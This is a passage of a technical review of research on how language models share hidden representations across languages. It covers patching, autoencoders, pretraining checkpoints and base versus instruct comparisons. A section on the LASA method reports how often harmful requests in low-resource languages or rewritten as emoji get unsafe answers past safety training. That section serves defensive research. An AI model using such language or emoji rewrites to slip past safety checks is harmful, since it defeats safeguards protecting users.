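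This test is easy to pass when there are only two options. A stricter version also requires *cos(eᵢ, fᵢ)* to exceed the similarity between different options within each language, which makes it a small-scale test of strong alignment. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of the Hindi story questions passed the original test, but only 64.9% passed the stricter one. A third measure, MEXA-T, leaves out the options and tests whether the question text is closer to its translation than to any other question text in the task.

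Ravisankar and colleagues then took the questions that the model answered correctly in English and split them into those it also got right in the other language and those it got wrong. For each measure, they compared the two groups at the layer where the overall score was highest. These are some of the differences for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level:

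| Task and language | DALI | Stricter DALI | MEXA-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, German | +6.8 | +4.3 | +14.4* |
| Reading, French | +5.1 | +6.6 | +11.9* |
| Reading, Hindi | +8.3* | +0.4 | +6.8* |
| Reading, Portuguese | +0.3 | −0.8 | +7.2 |
| Story endings, Hindi | +3.3* | +9.5* | +2.0* |
| Story endings, Spanish | +3.8* | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cause or effect, Thai | +3.9 | +3.5 | +1.6 |

In 30 of the 33 combinations of task, language and measure, overlap was higher for the questions that the model got right. Only eight of the differences were significant, five of them for Hindi. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 33 tests, so the pattern is probably real, but Ravisankar and colleagues overstate the association by calling it strong. All but two of the differences were under ten points. Some of the groups of questions that the model got wrong were small, with 109 questions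 for Portuguese reading comprehension and 115 for French, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference of five points.

The instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B had 13 significant differences out of 33. This doesn't establish that instruction tuning made overlap more important, because the count also depends on how many questions fell into each group.

A clumsily translated question could both have an unusual hidden state and be hard to answer, without one causing the other. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore used activation patching to test for a causal link, on questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in English but wrong in another language. Each prompt ended with "Answer:" and a space. They copied the hidden state of either the colon or the space from the English run into the run in the other language.

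For the 148 Italian reading questions, copying the colon's state had little effect before layer 14 but corrected 68.9% of the answers at that layer. It was much less effective in late layers, probably because the space's state already contained the wrong answer from the Italian text. Copying the space's state corrected more and more answers from layer 16 on, reaching nearly 100% at the last layer, where that state determines the answer.

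The copied state could contain only the letter of the correct option. As a control, the researchers copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. At layer 14, this corrected about 28% of the answers. The remaining 41 percentage points of corrections required a state from the matching question. Qian and Scherrer found the same contrast in a similar experiment on all three of their base models. In their experiment, content also first transferred at layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.

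The experiment shows that Llama can use a state computed from English text while it processes Italian. Ravisankar and colleagues also conclude that weak overlap with English causes the wrong answers, but this is harder to establish. The English state may already contain the substance of the answer by layer 14, in which case copying it would correct a mistake whatever the cause. It would be useful to also try copying states from a correct Spanish run. If those worked as well as the English ones, the Italian run's mistakes would not be due to weak overlap with English in particular.

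### More similarity without better results

If overlap helps, increasing it should improve transfer. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this on XLM-R, an encoder-only model with 270 million parameters. They trained it on German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Korean–Kazakh sentence pairs, using every combination of three objectives. The first brought translated sentences together, the second worked on single tokens, and the third was XLM-R's usual task of filling in hidden words.

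Next, the researchers trained each model on English examples of a task and tested it on nine other languages. The tasks were labelling parts of speech and classifying sentences. In one version of the experiment they trained the whole model, and in the other they trained only a final classification layer and left everything else fixed. These are the changes in accuracy compared with the original XLM-R, in percentage points:

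| Task | What they trained | Original accuracy | With the sentence objective | Token objective alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Whole model | 72% | 0 to +4 | −3 to +1 |
| Parts of speech | Final layer only | 63% | −4 to +7 | −9 to +1 |
| Sentence classification | Whole model | 88% | −1 to +1 | −4 to −2 |
| Sentence classification | Final layer only | 72% | +10 to +15 | −20 to −6 |

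Two details weaken Veitsman and colleagues' case against using similarity as a guide to transfer. The token objective did the most damage, but it was also the exception to a general decrease in distances between languages at layer 8, so its results are weak evidence that greater similarity can hurt. Most gains in cosine similarity were also below 0.02, partly because some language pairs were already very similar, so the study did not test whether a large increase in overlap would help.

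In the final row, bringing sentences together also clearly improved sentence classification, by at least ten points, as long as the rest of the model stayed fixed. When the researchers trained the whole model, the gain disappeared, perhaps because the original model already scored 88% and the English examples were enough for it to learn the task. For labelling parts of speech with a fixed model, the best results mostly came from training the model to fill in hidden words, without either objective for bringing languages together.

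The researchers' explanation uses gradients, which give the direction in which a model's parameters should change to reduce an error. If training takes a small step of size *η* to increase overlap, the effect on a task is approximately:

*change in task error ≈ −η × (g_task · g_overlap)*

Here *g_task* and *g_overlap* are the two gradients. When they are at right angles, their product is zero and the step neither helps nor harms the task. For parts of speech, the gradients were often nearly at right angles or pointed in opposing directions. For sentence classification, their directions were more similar, which fits the results in the table. The formula describes single small steps rather than a whole training run, and decoder-only models could behave differently.

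A second study casts doubt on whether similar features have the same function in different languages. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five decoder-only models school mathematics problems in six languages and kept the problems that each model solved in all six. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the hidden states at each layer. The first learned only to reconstruct the states. The second, GI-SAE, also learned to give similar features to solutions of the same problem in different languages.

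The researchers took the features that were active for the same problem in two languages, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. They considered the features more interchangeable if the change per swapped feature was smaller.

| Model | Features shared between languages, ordinary autoencoder | Average gain in CKA with GI-SAE | Layers where GI-SAE made features more interchangeable |
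|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Llama had the largest gain in CKA but improved in fewer than half of its layers, and Gemma didn't improve in any. CKA similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that features are interchangeable. But GI-SAE changes only how the hidden states are described. The models were the same in both conditions, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the hidden states themselves became more similar.

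Even with the ordinary autoencoder, features shared between languages were often not interchangeable. At layer 15 of Gemma, 96.5% of the active features were the same in two languages, yet swapping their values changed the most likely next token in 63.3% of cases. At a representative Gemma layer, swapping in features from a different problem caused slightly less disruption than swapping in features from the same problem. Many of Gemma's shared features may therefore be active in any solution and contain little information about the particular problem.

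The measure also affects the results. Bogdanov and Huang divide the change by the number of shared features, and GI-SAE usually increases that number, so the change per feature can fall even when the total change grows. This happened at layer 17 of Qwen3 1.7B, where the share of changed predictions rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. If we count changed predictions instead, GI-SAE helped in 21 of the 25 Qwen layers, so the contrast between Qwen and Gemma remains. For every model except Phi-3-mini, the layers with the highest CKA were near the output, probably because the comparison used the token just before the answer, and the answer is usually the same number in every language.

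In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. They looked for features that were active when the model was about to translate, in four settings with different combinations of Chinese, English and Japanese. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four settings. The researchers then doubled each feature or set it to zero and scored the translations on a scale where 100 is roughly perfect.

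In each model, only one feature consistently improved translation when doubled and worsened it when removed. In Gemma 2, doubling this feature raised the translation score by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 language settings tested, including settings without English. Most of the other 21 features had small effects or effects that reversed between settings. A feature's presence in several languages is therefore weak evidence that it affects the model's output in those languages, but the exceptions show that a single feature can influence a task across languages.

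### Safety training in the middle layers

Safety training is a practical test of transfer between languages. In *LASA* (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize harmful requests from a middle layer, where representations should depend more on meaning than on language.

To find the layer, they used the silhouette score, which measures how well points fit into given groups. For each hidden state, *a* is its average distance from the other members of its group and *b* is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group:

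*s = (b − a) / max(a, b)*

The researchers calculated the average score once with the states grouped by language and once with them grouped by request, which put translations of the same request in one group. They chose the layer where the request score exceeded the language score by the most and called it the semantic bottleneck. In seven post-trained models, it was at a relative depth between 0.44 and 0.68. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was layer 14, the same layer number as in the two patching experiments on the base version, although the three studies may count layers slightly differently.

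They then trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the hidden state at that layer. When it detects a harmful request, the system adds a short written note telling the model to refuse, and the researchers trained the model to follow such notes. All the training was in English, Chinese and Korean. The tests used ten languages and two sets of harmful requests, MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer, with the best of six ordinary training methods chosen separately for each row:

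| Model and test | Languages | Before training | Best ordinary method | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | Swahili | 46 | 19 | 8 |
| | Bengali | 39 | 9 | 5 |
| | Average of ten | 21.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Swahili | 58 | 23 | 16 |
| | Bengali | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| | Average of ten | 28.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiJail | Swahili | 56 | 44 | 13 |
| | Bengali | 27 | 11 | 5 |
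| | Average of ten | 12.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | Swahili | 86 | 56 | 25 |
| | Bengali | 52 | 14 | 16 |
| | Average of ten | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

LASA reduced unsafe answers in Llama from 24.7% to 2.8%, averaged over both tests. Most of that reduction doesn't depend on the middle layer, since ordinary training on the same three languages also transferred well to most of the other languages. LASA's clearest advantage was in Swahili, especially in Qwen. In Bengali on HarmBench, LASA did slightly worse than the best ordinary method.

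The Swahili figures are also the least certain. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were safe, and its judgments matched human ones 96.5% of the time on average but only 80% in Swahili. An error rate of that size could change the figures considerably, but it probably couldn't produce the whole difference between 44% and 13%.

LASA has a classifier and written notes that the ordinary methods lack, so its advantage might come from those rather than from overlap. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on other layers of Llama. With the last layer, 8.0% of answers were unsafe, compared with 4.4% for the best ordinary method. Results improved with layers closer to the semantic bottleneck, so the choice of layer evidently matters. This pattern fits the idea that when translations lie close together, a boundary between harmful and harmless requests learned in three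 languages also works in others. But middle layers may also contain clearer information about harm than the last layer, even within one language. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The method also depends on the meaning being explicit. Requests rewritten with emoji that closely matched the words got an unsafe answer 3% of the time. This rose to 11% when the emoji only hinted at the meaning, compared with 4% for the best ordinary method.

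### What swaps add to measurements, and what they leave open

Qian and Scherrer found in Gemma 3 4B that features that distinguish two languages can have little effect on which one the model writes in. At layers 24 and 25, 50 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference between prompts for two related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. But changing those features, or even the whole hidden state of the last token, rarely changed the language of the output. At layer 16, adding one direction to the hidden state switched most outputs to English, but no small set of features they tried did the same.

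A failed swap is weak evidence, though, because later layers may recover the same information from other tokens. For instance, the model might choose between Swedish and Nynorsk based on the language name earlier in the prompt.

A successful swap shows that later layers can use a state from another language, but the model may not normally depend on this compatibility. The copied state also includes other information, such as any progress towards an answer, which could affect the result. Controls with unrelated sentences or the same answer letter rule out some of these effects. A swap also doesn't show how much overlap is enough. To test that, researchers would need to vary the similarity gradually while keeping the rest of the state fixed, and measure performance at each step.

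The patching results for Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 come from base models, and the plain model names in Dumas and colleagues' study suggest that its Llama 2 results do too. Base models can therefore use hidden states across languages without instruction tuning, though tuning could still strengthen or weaken this ability. None of the three groups ran the same swap on both a base model and its instruct version, but Qian and Scherrer name instruction-tuned versions as a next step.

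## When the overlap forms during pretraining

A base model that can use hidden states across languages must have learned to do so during pretraining. Pretraining takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and developers usually release only the final model. To find out when the overlap forms, researchers need published intermediate checkpoints or models they train themselves.

### From language-specific to shared neurons

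Riemenschneider and Frank, in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied checkpoints of BLOOM 560M, a 24-layer model trained on 46 natural languages, between training steps 1,000 and 400,000. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to identify a sentence's language from the hidden state of one randomly chosen token.

At step 1,000, the probes did well at every layer and improved slightly towards the output. By step 400,000, accuracy in the first layer had dropped to 57%. Across the layers, it rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered to match the early checkpoint. The researchers interpret this as compression, in which a model with limited capacity saves space by replacing separate representations for each language with shared ones.

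The decline in the middle layers is weak evidence for this by itself. The probes had only 80 training sentences per language, so the information may have become harder to extract without disappearing. Basirat also found no dip in the middle layers of the fully trained BLOOM 1.7B.

There is better evidence from individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks. Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", collected sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated them. They then identified the 500 neurons in each language whose activity best distinguished the two groups. At step 1,000, these "expert" neurons were most concentrated in the first layer, which suggests that they mainly responded to particular words. By step 100,000, many were in deeper layers.

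Late in training, two languages shared about a sixth of their experts on average, whereas random sets of 500 would share less than 1%. The shared experts were mostly in layers 10 to 17, a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.7. Agreement between languages hardly changed after step 100,000, roughly a sixth of the way through training (50 to 60 billion tokens). BLOOM 7B and a small model the researchers trained on 16 languages followed similar trends.

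The researchers also set the experts for a concept to their typical values and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, neurons identified from Spanish sentences about earthquakes led mainly to Spanish text on the subject. At step 400,000, the text was still related to earthquakes but mostly in English. The neurons had apparently stopped being tied to Spanish, although a later checkpoint may also be more likely to write English without a prompt. Neurons identified from Swahili did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

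In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) found that the overlap developed less steadily in three BLOOM models. For grammatical features such as number and gender, they identified the 50 most informative coordinates of the hidden state in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. This overlap grew steadily only in the 1.7B model, which had four usable checkpoints. It almost vanished at step 600,000 in the 560M model and at step 400,000 in the 1.1B model, where it later recovered.

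Both of those checkpoints also did badly in English, so the problem wasn't specific to the overlap. The checkpoint files may have been faulty. Riemenschneider and Frank excluded two checkpoints of BLOOM 560M that seemed to be corrupted, probably including the one at step 600,000, since their results stop at step 400,000. Wang, Minervini and Ponti also considered that the checkpoints might have been saved incorrectly, but pointed out that another group had seen a similar drop in XLM-R.

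### Swapping concepts at 26 checkpoints

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use a concept from one language to write in another, which shared neurons alone don't show. They applied the patching method of Dumas and colleagues to 26 pretraining checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B. They averaged the hidden states for a word such as "mill" over up to 42 language pairs, then inserted the average into a prompt to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model wrote "moulin", French for "mill", it had used the concept without having seen it in either language of the prompt.

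Throughout training, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally for most language pairs. Körner and colleagues conclude that the shared space forms early. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion of 4 trillion tokens, or 1.2% of training. However, many outputs at the first two checkpoints were gibberish or unrelated words, and equal accuracy is weak evidence when both accuracies are low. The model's ability to produce inserted concepts therefore probably became useful somewhat later.

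Another experiment gives evidence against an early stage in which the model has good representations of English but has not yet connected other languages to them. The researchers also inserted hidden states from prompts that copied an English word. When the output was English, these at first worked better than the averages from other languages. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the averages did as well or better, even though English made up half of the training data in this phase.

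Körner and colleagues found little sign that separate representations for each language came long before the shared ones. BLOOM's neurons still led mainly to Spanish text at step 10,000, but that was after only about 5 billion tokens. EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes too late to show a stage that early, so the two results may not conflict.

Some of the improvement over normal translation also came from a change in behaviour rather than better knowledge. When translating from French into English, EuroLLM normally copied "tour" and translated "avocat" as "avocado", but after the swap it wrote "tower" and "attorney". Averaging over many languages removes the extra meanings a word has in only one of them, so it can make a concept clearer than in the model's ordinary processing.

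Similar swaps also worked in Apertus and, more surprisingly, in OLMo 2, whose developers trained it mainly on English.

### How much depends on the language mixture

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models with 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They also trained a model without English, in which each of the other four languages made up 25% of the data.

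A transcoder replaces a feed-forward block. It represents the block's input as a few active features from a large learned list and reconstructs the block's output from them. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature found at one layer can also help reconstruct the outputs of later layers, which lets researchers trace its influence through the model.

For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues counted the text samples in each language that activated it. If *p* is a language's share of those samples, the feature's multilingual score is:

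*score = −(sum of p log p over the five languages) / log 5*

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This was true even when English made up 90% of the data and each of the other languages only 2.5%, or about 89 million tokens. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so shared features can form in the middle layers without English.

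Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. However, their 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer. Those models were also trained on simple children's stories rather than web text, so depth alone may not explain the difference. A high score shows only that a feature is active in several languages, not that it has the same function in each.

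The mixture did affect how well the models could use the shared features in a given language. In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features related to "men and women" was missing when the model had to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic. The group was present in the models trained on 50% English or less, and adding it artificially to the 90% model made that model answer correctly.

The paper also reports that overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. These figures are hard to interpret because, by the paper's definition, at least half of the samples that activate a language-specific feature must come from that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if its samples were split exactly evenly between them, so overlaps this large should be impossible.

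Texts that contain more than one language might be what connects the languages. In Doshi and colleagues' experiments with invented languages, a probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the model's training data mixed the two. In ordinary web data, about 2% of the text is bilingual. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing this text lowered translation scores by 56% but left question answering across languages and general reasoning about the same. The study compared performance rather than hidden states, so the overlap could still have changed.

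*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* has a conclusion similar to Shao and colleagues'. The study compared four English–Finnish models, each trained on 200 billion tokens with a different proportion of translated sentence pairs.

How the training text is arranged can still matter. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English and one other language. In one version, they put a translated one-sentence summary at the start of each English document. In another, they included the same summaries as separate documents. They then inserted a word's hidden state into a translation prompt for a different word and recorded how often the model translated the inserted word, averaged over the first 15 starting layers:

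| Direction | No summaries | Summaries as separate documents | Summary before its document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English | 39.8% | 37.2% | 58.8% |
| English to Japanese | 18.6% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| Hindi to English | 52.7% | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| English to Hindi | 36.3% | 24.1% | 46.4% |
| Bengali to English | 37.3% | 29.7% | 46.1% |
| English to Bengali | 5.4% | 1.3% | 15.4% |

In all six directions, pairing each summary with its document gave better results than separating them, even though the text was the same. But models trained without the summaries could already use many concepts across languages, so deliberate pairing strengthens this ability but is not necessary for it.

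The vocabulary, which is fixed before training starts, also limits overlap. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares tokenizers that each have 64,000 tokens but cover different numbers of languages. Overlap in the early to middle layers was substantially higher when 5 languages shared the vocabulary than when 419 did. The difference appeared within 2 to 5 billion training tokens and persisted to the last checkpoint, at 30 billion.

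Separate models that are each trained on a single language still arrange their representations somewhat similarly. Zhou and colleagues found that this similarity was greater when the models had more data, more parameters or more closely related languages.

### How a second language changes English

If languages share representations, learning a second language could change how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers. It compared English-only models with bilingual models that also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

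The researchers chose 1,000 English concepts and 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. A concept's position on a contrast is *x · u*, where *x* is its vector and *u* is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other in the same model. "Wedding dress", for example, might be closer to white in one model and to red in another. The disagreement between models A and B on a contrast is:

*D = mean over concepts of |position in A − position in B|*

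Even two English-only models disagree if they start from different random numbers, called seeds. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted the average disagreement between such models. The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, but small next to the disagreement between seeds:

| What the two models had in common | Disagreement between seeds | Median excess | Excess relative to seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
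| Amount of English, same documents | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training, same documents | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training, different documents | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was small at the input, grew through the middle layers and shrank again towards the output. It was already present at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps (about 16 million tokens). Across the comparisons with shared documents, it averaged 0.39 for the main concepts and 0.48 for common physical words such as body parts, so it wasn't limited to culturally loaded concepts.

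Mukherjee and colleagues first aligned each pair of models by rotating one model's vectors to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They emphasize that the disagreement remains after this step, but a rotation can't affect this measure because it turns *x* and *u* together, leaving *x · u* unchanged. This is why the average excess was exactly the same, 0.386, for two different rotations. The result reflects how each model arranges its own concepts, not where the two models store them.

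The 32 positive results are also weaker evidence for an effect than they seem. The estimate of seed variation comes from only three pairs of English-only models, and each bilingual condition has one seed. The comparisons reuse English-only models, so one unusual model could affect many comparisons. Even the longest training runs used only about 98 million tokens, far fewer than for any model in ordinary use.

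If the effect is real, the arrangement of concepts in the middle layers would depend on which languages the model had learned, so the shared space wouldn't be a fixed, neutral set of concepts that every language connects to. An English concept could have a different position in a model also trained on Chinese than in one also trained on French.

That result is compatible with a shared space, because the study compares English across two models rather than English with Chinese in one model. A bilingual model could give an English word and its Chinese translation nearly identical hidden states, even if both differ from the state an English-only model gives the English word. Sharing could even cause the shift, since training on Chinese text would then change the representations the model uses for English. Competition for limited capacity could also cause it, even if the two languages were represented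 separately.

### What is left for instruction tuning to create

The BLOOM and EuroLLM checkpoints and the models trained from scratch had no instruction tuning, yet they shared neurons, features or usable concepts across languages. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the general cause of the overlap.

Instruction tuning could still create overlap in some cases. Most of these experiments used single words, grammatical features or short prompts, so they provide less evidence about whole sentences and complex reasoning. Sharing was also much weaker for some languages. EuroLLM had no Swahili in its training data, for example, and the results of swaps into prompts with Swahili words fluctuated considerably between checkpoints. Tuning could create overlap for such a language if the tuning data included it.

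An increase in overlap after multilingual instruction tuning could come from seeing more text in those languages rather than from the instructions themselves. In the last 10% of EuroLLM's pretraining, its developers added more high-quality text and switched from translations paired mainly with English to texts aligned across several languages. Word translation improved, especially for languages with less data, such as Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suspect the new translations were responsible, although the other data changed at the same time. To separate the effect of instructions from that of additional text, researchers would need to train the same base model on similar multilingual text without instructions.

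## Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model compared

Comparing a base model with its instruct version is the most direct way to see how post-training affects the overlap between languages. In most published comparisons, the middle layers keep much the same pattern. The clearest change is in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 8B. But the researchers measured different things, and some didn't compare the hidden states of translations at all.

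### What a fair comparison requires

Both versions should process the same parallel sentences, and researchers should pool the hidden states in the same way. They also need to measure unrelated sentences. Let *T* be the average cosine of translations and *U* the average cosine of unrelated sentences in different languages. The change in overlap is then:

*change in overlap = (T_instruct − T_base) − (U_instruct − U_base)*

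Suppose post-training raises every cosine by 0.1:

| | Base | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Overlap is no greater in the instruct models. The similarity in the first row is higher, but the similarity between unrelated sentences has risen by the same amount. The gap between the two shrinks when all vectors become more similar, so retrieval accuracy is a useful second measure.

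The format of the input can also distort the comparison. Instruct models normally receive requests in a chat template, a fixed format with markers for each speaker and often a standard opening message. If researchers use the template only for the instruct model, the two versions do not process the same text.

Averaging over all the tokens then makes the problem worse. Suppose that two sentence vectors *e* and *f* have length 1, and that the template adds an equal number of tokens to each sentence. The average of the template tokens also has length 1 and is at right angles to both sentence vectors. The cosine of the combined averages is:

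*cos = (e·f + 1) / 2*

The template alone raises the cosine between translations from 0.4 to 0.7 and the cosine between unrelated sentences from 0 to 0.5. The gap between the two cosines therefore shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2.

Researchers can exclude the template's tokens by averaging over only the sentence's own. Those tokens can still pick up information from the template through attention, so it is best to run both versions with and without it. Runs without the template show how the changed parameters affect the results for identical input, while runs with it show how the instruct model behaves in ordinary use, although the template's markers may have been rare in a base model's training data.

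None of the comparisons of released models below reports the change in this gap. The closest is a study of questions about English texts.

### Questions in one language about a text in another

In this task, a model reads an English paragraph and a question about it in, say, Thai, and has to copy the answer from the paragraph. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, used it to test more than 40 models. Their questions came from XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions with parallel versions in 12 languages, including English. Each prompt also contained two worked examples. The scores are F1, which here measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

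| Model | English questions, base → post-trained | Other languages, base → post-trained | Gap, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 → 77.9 | 49.0 → 72.1 | 27.0 → 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.4 → 83.3 | 58.7 → 73.1 | 23.7 → 10.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 → 83.7 | 66.8 → 78.7 | 13.6 → 5.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.4 → 81.8 | 57.5 → 76.4 | 4.9 → 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86.0 → 77.1 | 78.9 → 66.0 | 7.1 → 11.1 |
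| Mistral v0.3 7B | 79.6 → 62.0 | 58.7 → 56.6 | 20.8 → 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite 16B | 73.8 → 70.3 | 44.7 → 54.0 | 29.2 → 16.3 |

The gap between English and the other languages narrowed in five of the seven pairs. In Mistral, it narrowed only because the English score fell more than the average for the others. The most striking case is Llama 3.1 8B, whose average for the other 11 languages rose by 23 points while its English score hardly changed.

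The base model could already answer questions in these languages. When the text and the question were in the same language other than English, it scored 70.3 on average, while the instruct version scored 65.0. The improvement from post-training was therefore specific to tasks that combined two languages.

The worked examples also matter. Without them, the English score rose from 37.6 to 64.5 from the base to the instruction-tuned model, while the average for the other languages rose from 31.9 to 51.1, so the gap widened from 5.7 to 13.4 points. One explanation is that the examples already show the base model how to do the task in English, leaving room to improve mainly in the other languages. Without examples, the base model does badly in every language.

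Gao and colleagues also checked whether the models used the right part of the text, regardless of what they then wrote. They altered parts of the text to see which one most affected the first word of the answer. In the 8B base model, the part with the most effect contained the correct answer for 66.6% of the English questions and 67.6% of the questions in other languages. In the instruct version, the figures were 89.9% and 83.4%. By this measure, the model did no worse in the other languages than in English before post-training, and it improved more in English afterward. This makes it less likely that the higher F1 scores came from new overlap between languages.

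### Where the hidden states changed

To compare hidden states, the researchers used a similarity ratio. Let *eᵢ* be a hidden state from the all-English version of prompt *i*, and *xᵢ* the corresponding hidden state when the question is in language *x*. The ratio is:

*S = mean of cos(eᵢ, xᵢ) / mean of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) for i ≠ j*

A ratio above 1 means that a prompt is, on average, more similar to its English version than to other prompts in the same language. The ratio therefore resembles a test of strong alignment and, unlike raw cosine similarity, includes a baseline.

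The ratio doesn't fully correct for anisotropy, though. In the earlier example with three coordinates, it is 0.836 / 0.982, or 0.85. If the shared coordinate grows from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 0.998. Post-training could therefore push the ratio towards 1 by making all vectors more alike, without changing how the model represents meaning or language.

The ratio followed a different pattern for each part of the prompt. These patterns were broadly the same in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1:

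| Part of the prompt | Pattern across the layers | Main change after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Rises to a peak at a relative depth of about 0.33, then falls | No clear change |
| English text | Two peaks, with the higher one at about 0.7 | More difference between languages |
| Last token | Reaches a plateau at about 0.5 | Smaller drop in the last layers, especially in the 8B model |

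According to the study's abstract, models learn to encode questions in pretraining and to retrieve answers in post-training. But in the detailed results, the researchers find both phases in the base models and conclude that post-training preserves them. Post-training therefore seems to have improved retrieval rather than created it.

The curve for the question is the most relevant to overlap between languages, but some of the similarity could come from the English text before the question rather than from the translated question. Attention can add the same information from that text to both versions of the question. Unrelated prompts usually don't share this information because they contain different texts.

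The English text is the same in both versions, and only the language of the examples before it differs. After post-training, the ratio tended to be lower for languages close to English, such as Spanish and Romanian, and higher for Arabic and Vietnamese. An average over all languages could hide these opposite changes. The changes show how the language of the examples affects the way the model processes English, not whether translations overlap.

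The clear gain was at the last token, whose hidden state predicts the first word of the answer. In the 8B base model, the ratio dropped sharply in the last few layers for every language. In the instruct version, the ratio dropped much less, and it rose for languages with a Latin alphabet. An overall increase in anisotropy can't easily explain why the direction of the change depended on the alphabet.

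This gain in the last layers can be explained by the task, without involving the middle layers. All the versions of a prompt have the same correct answer in English, whereas ordinary translations need different continuations. A model that does the task well should therefore have similar final hidden states for all the versions. The gain shows that the model became better at reaching the same answer, which it could do without any increase in the overlap of translated text.

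The base and instruct curves could also come from different questions, which would complicate the comparison. The curves used questions that Gao and colleagues called "balanced", meaning that a model had an F1 score above 50 on them in every language. Which questions qualify therefore depends on each model's answers.

### The researchers' own tuned model and the 70B result

Meta's instruct model went through several kinds of post-training, so the researchers also tuned the 8B base model using only Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions that they describe as multilingual. One pass through the data took 15 hours on eight processors. The tuned model scored 78.8 on questions in English and 70.8 on questions in the other languages. Instruction tuning alone therefore raised the score in the other languages by 21.8 points, compared with 23.1 for Meta's version.

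This model's last-token similarity also declined less in the last layers than the base model's did. Preference training therefore isn't necessary for either change. This is better evidence about instruction tuning than any comparison with Meta's instruct model, but it doesn't show which feature of the data caused the changes. It could be the question-and-answer format, the multilingual examples or general practice at following directions.

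The result for the 70B model was weaker. After post-training, its score in the other languages rose by 14 points, but the last-token similarity still dropped sharply in the last layers. The researchers think this partly explains why the 70B instruct model has a larger gap between English and the other languages than the 8B one. They suggest that its post-training was insufficient and favoured languages similar to English, but they didn't test this by training the model further.

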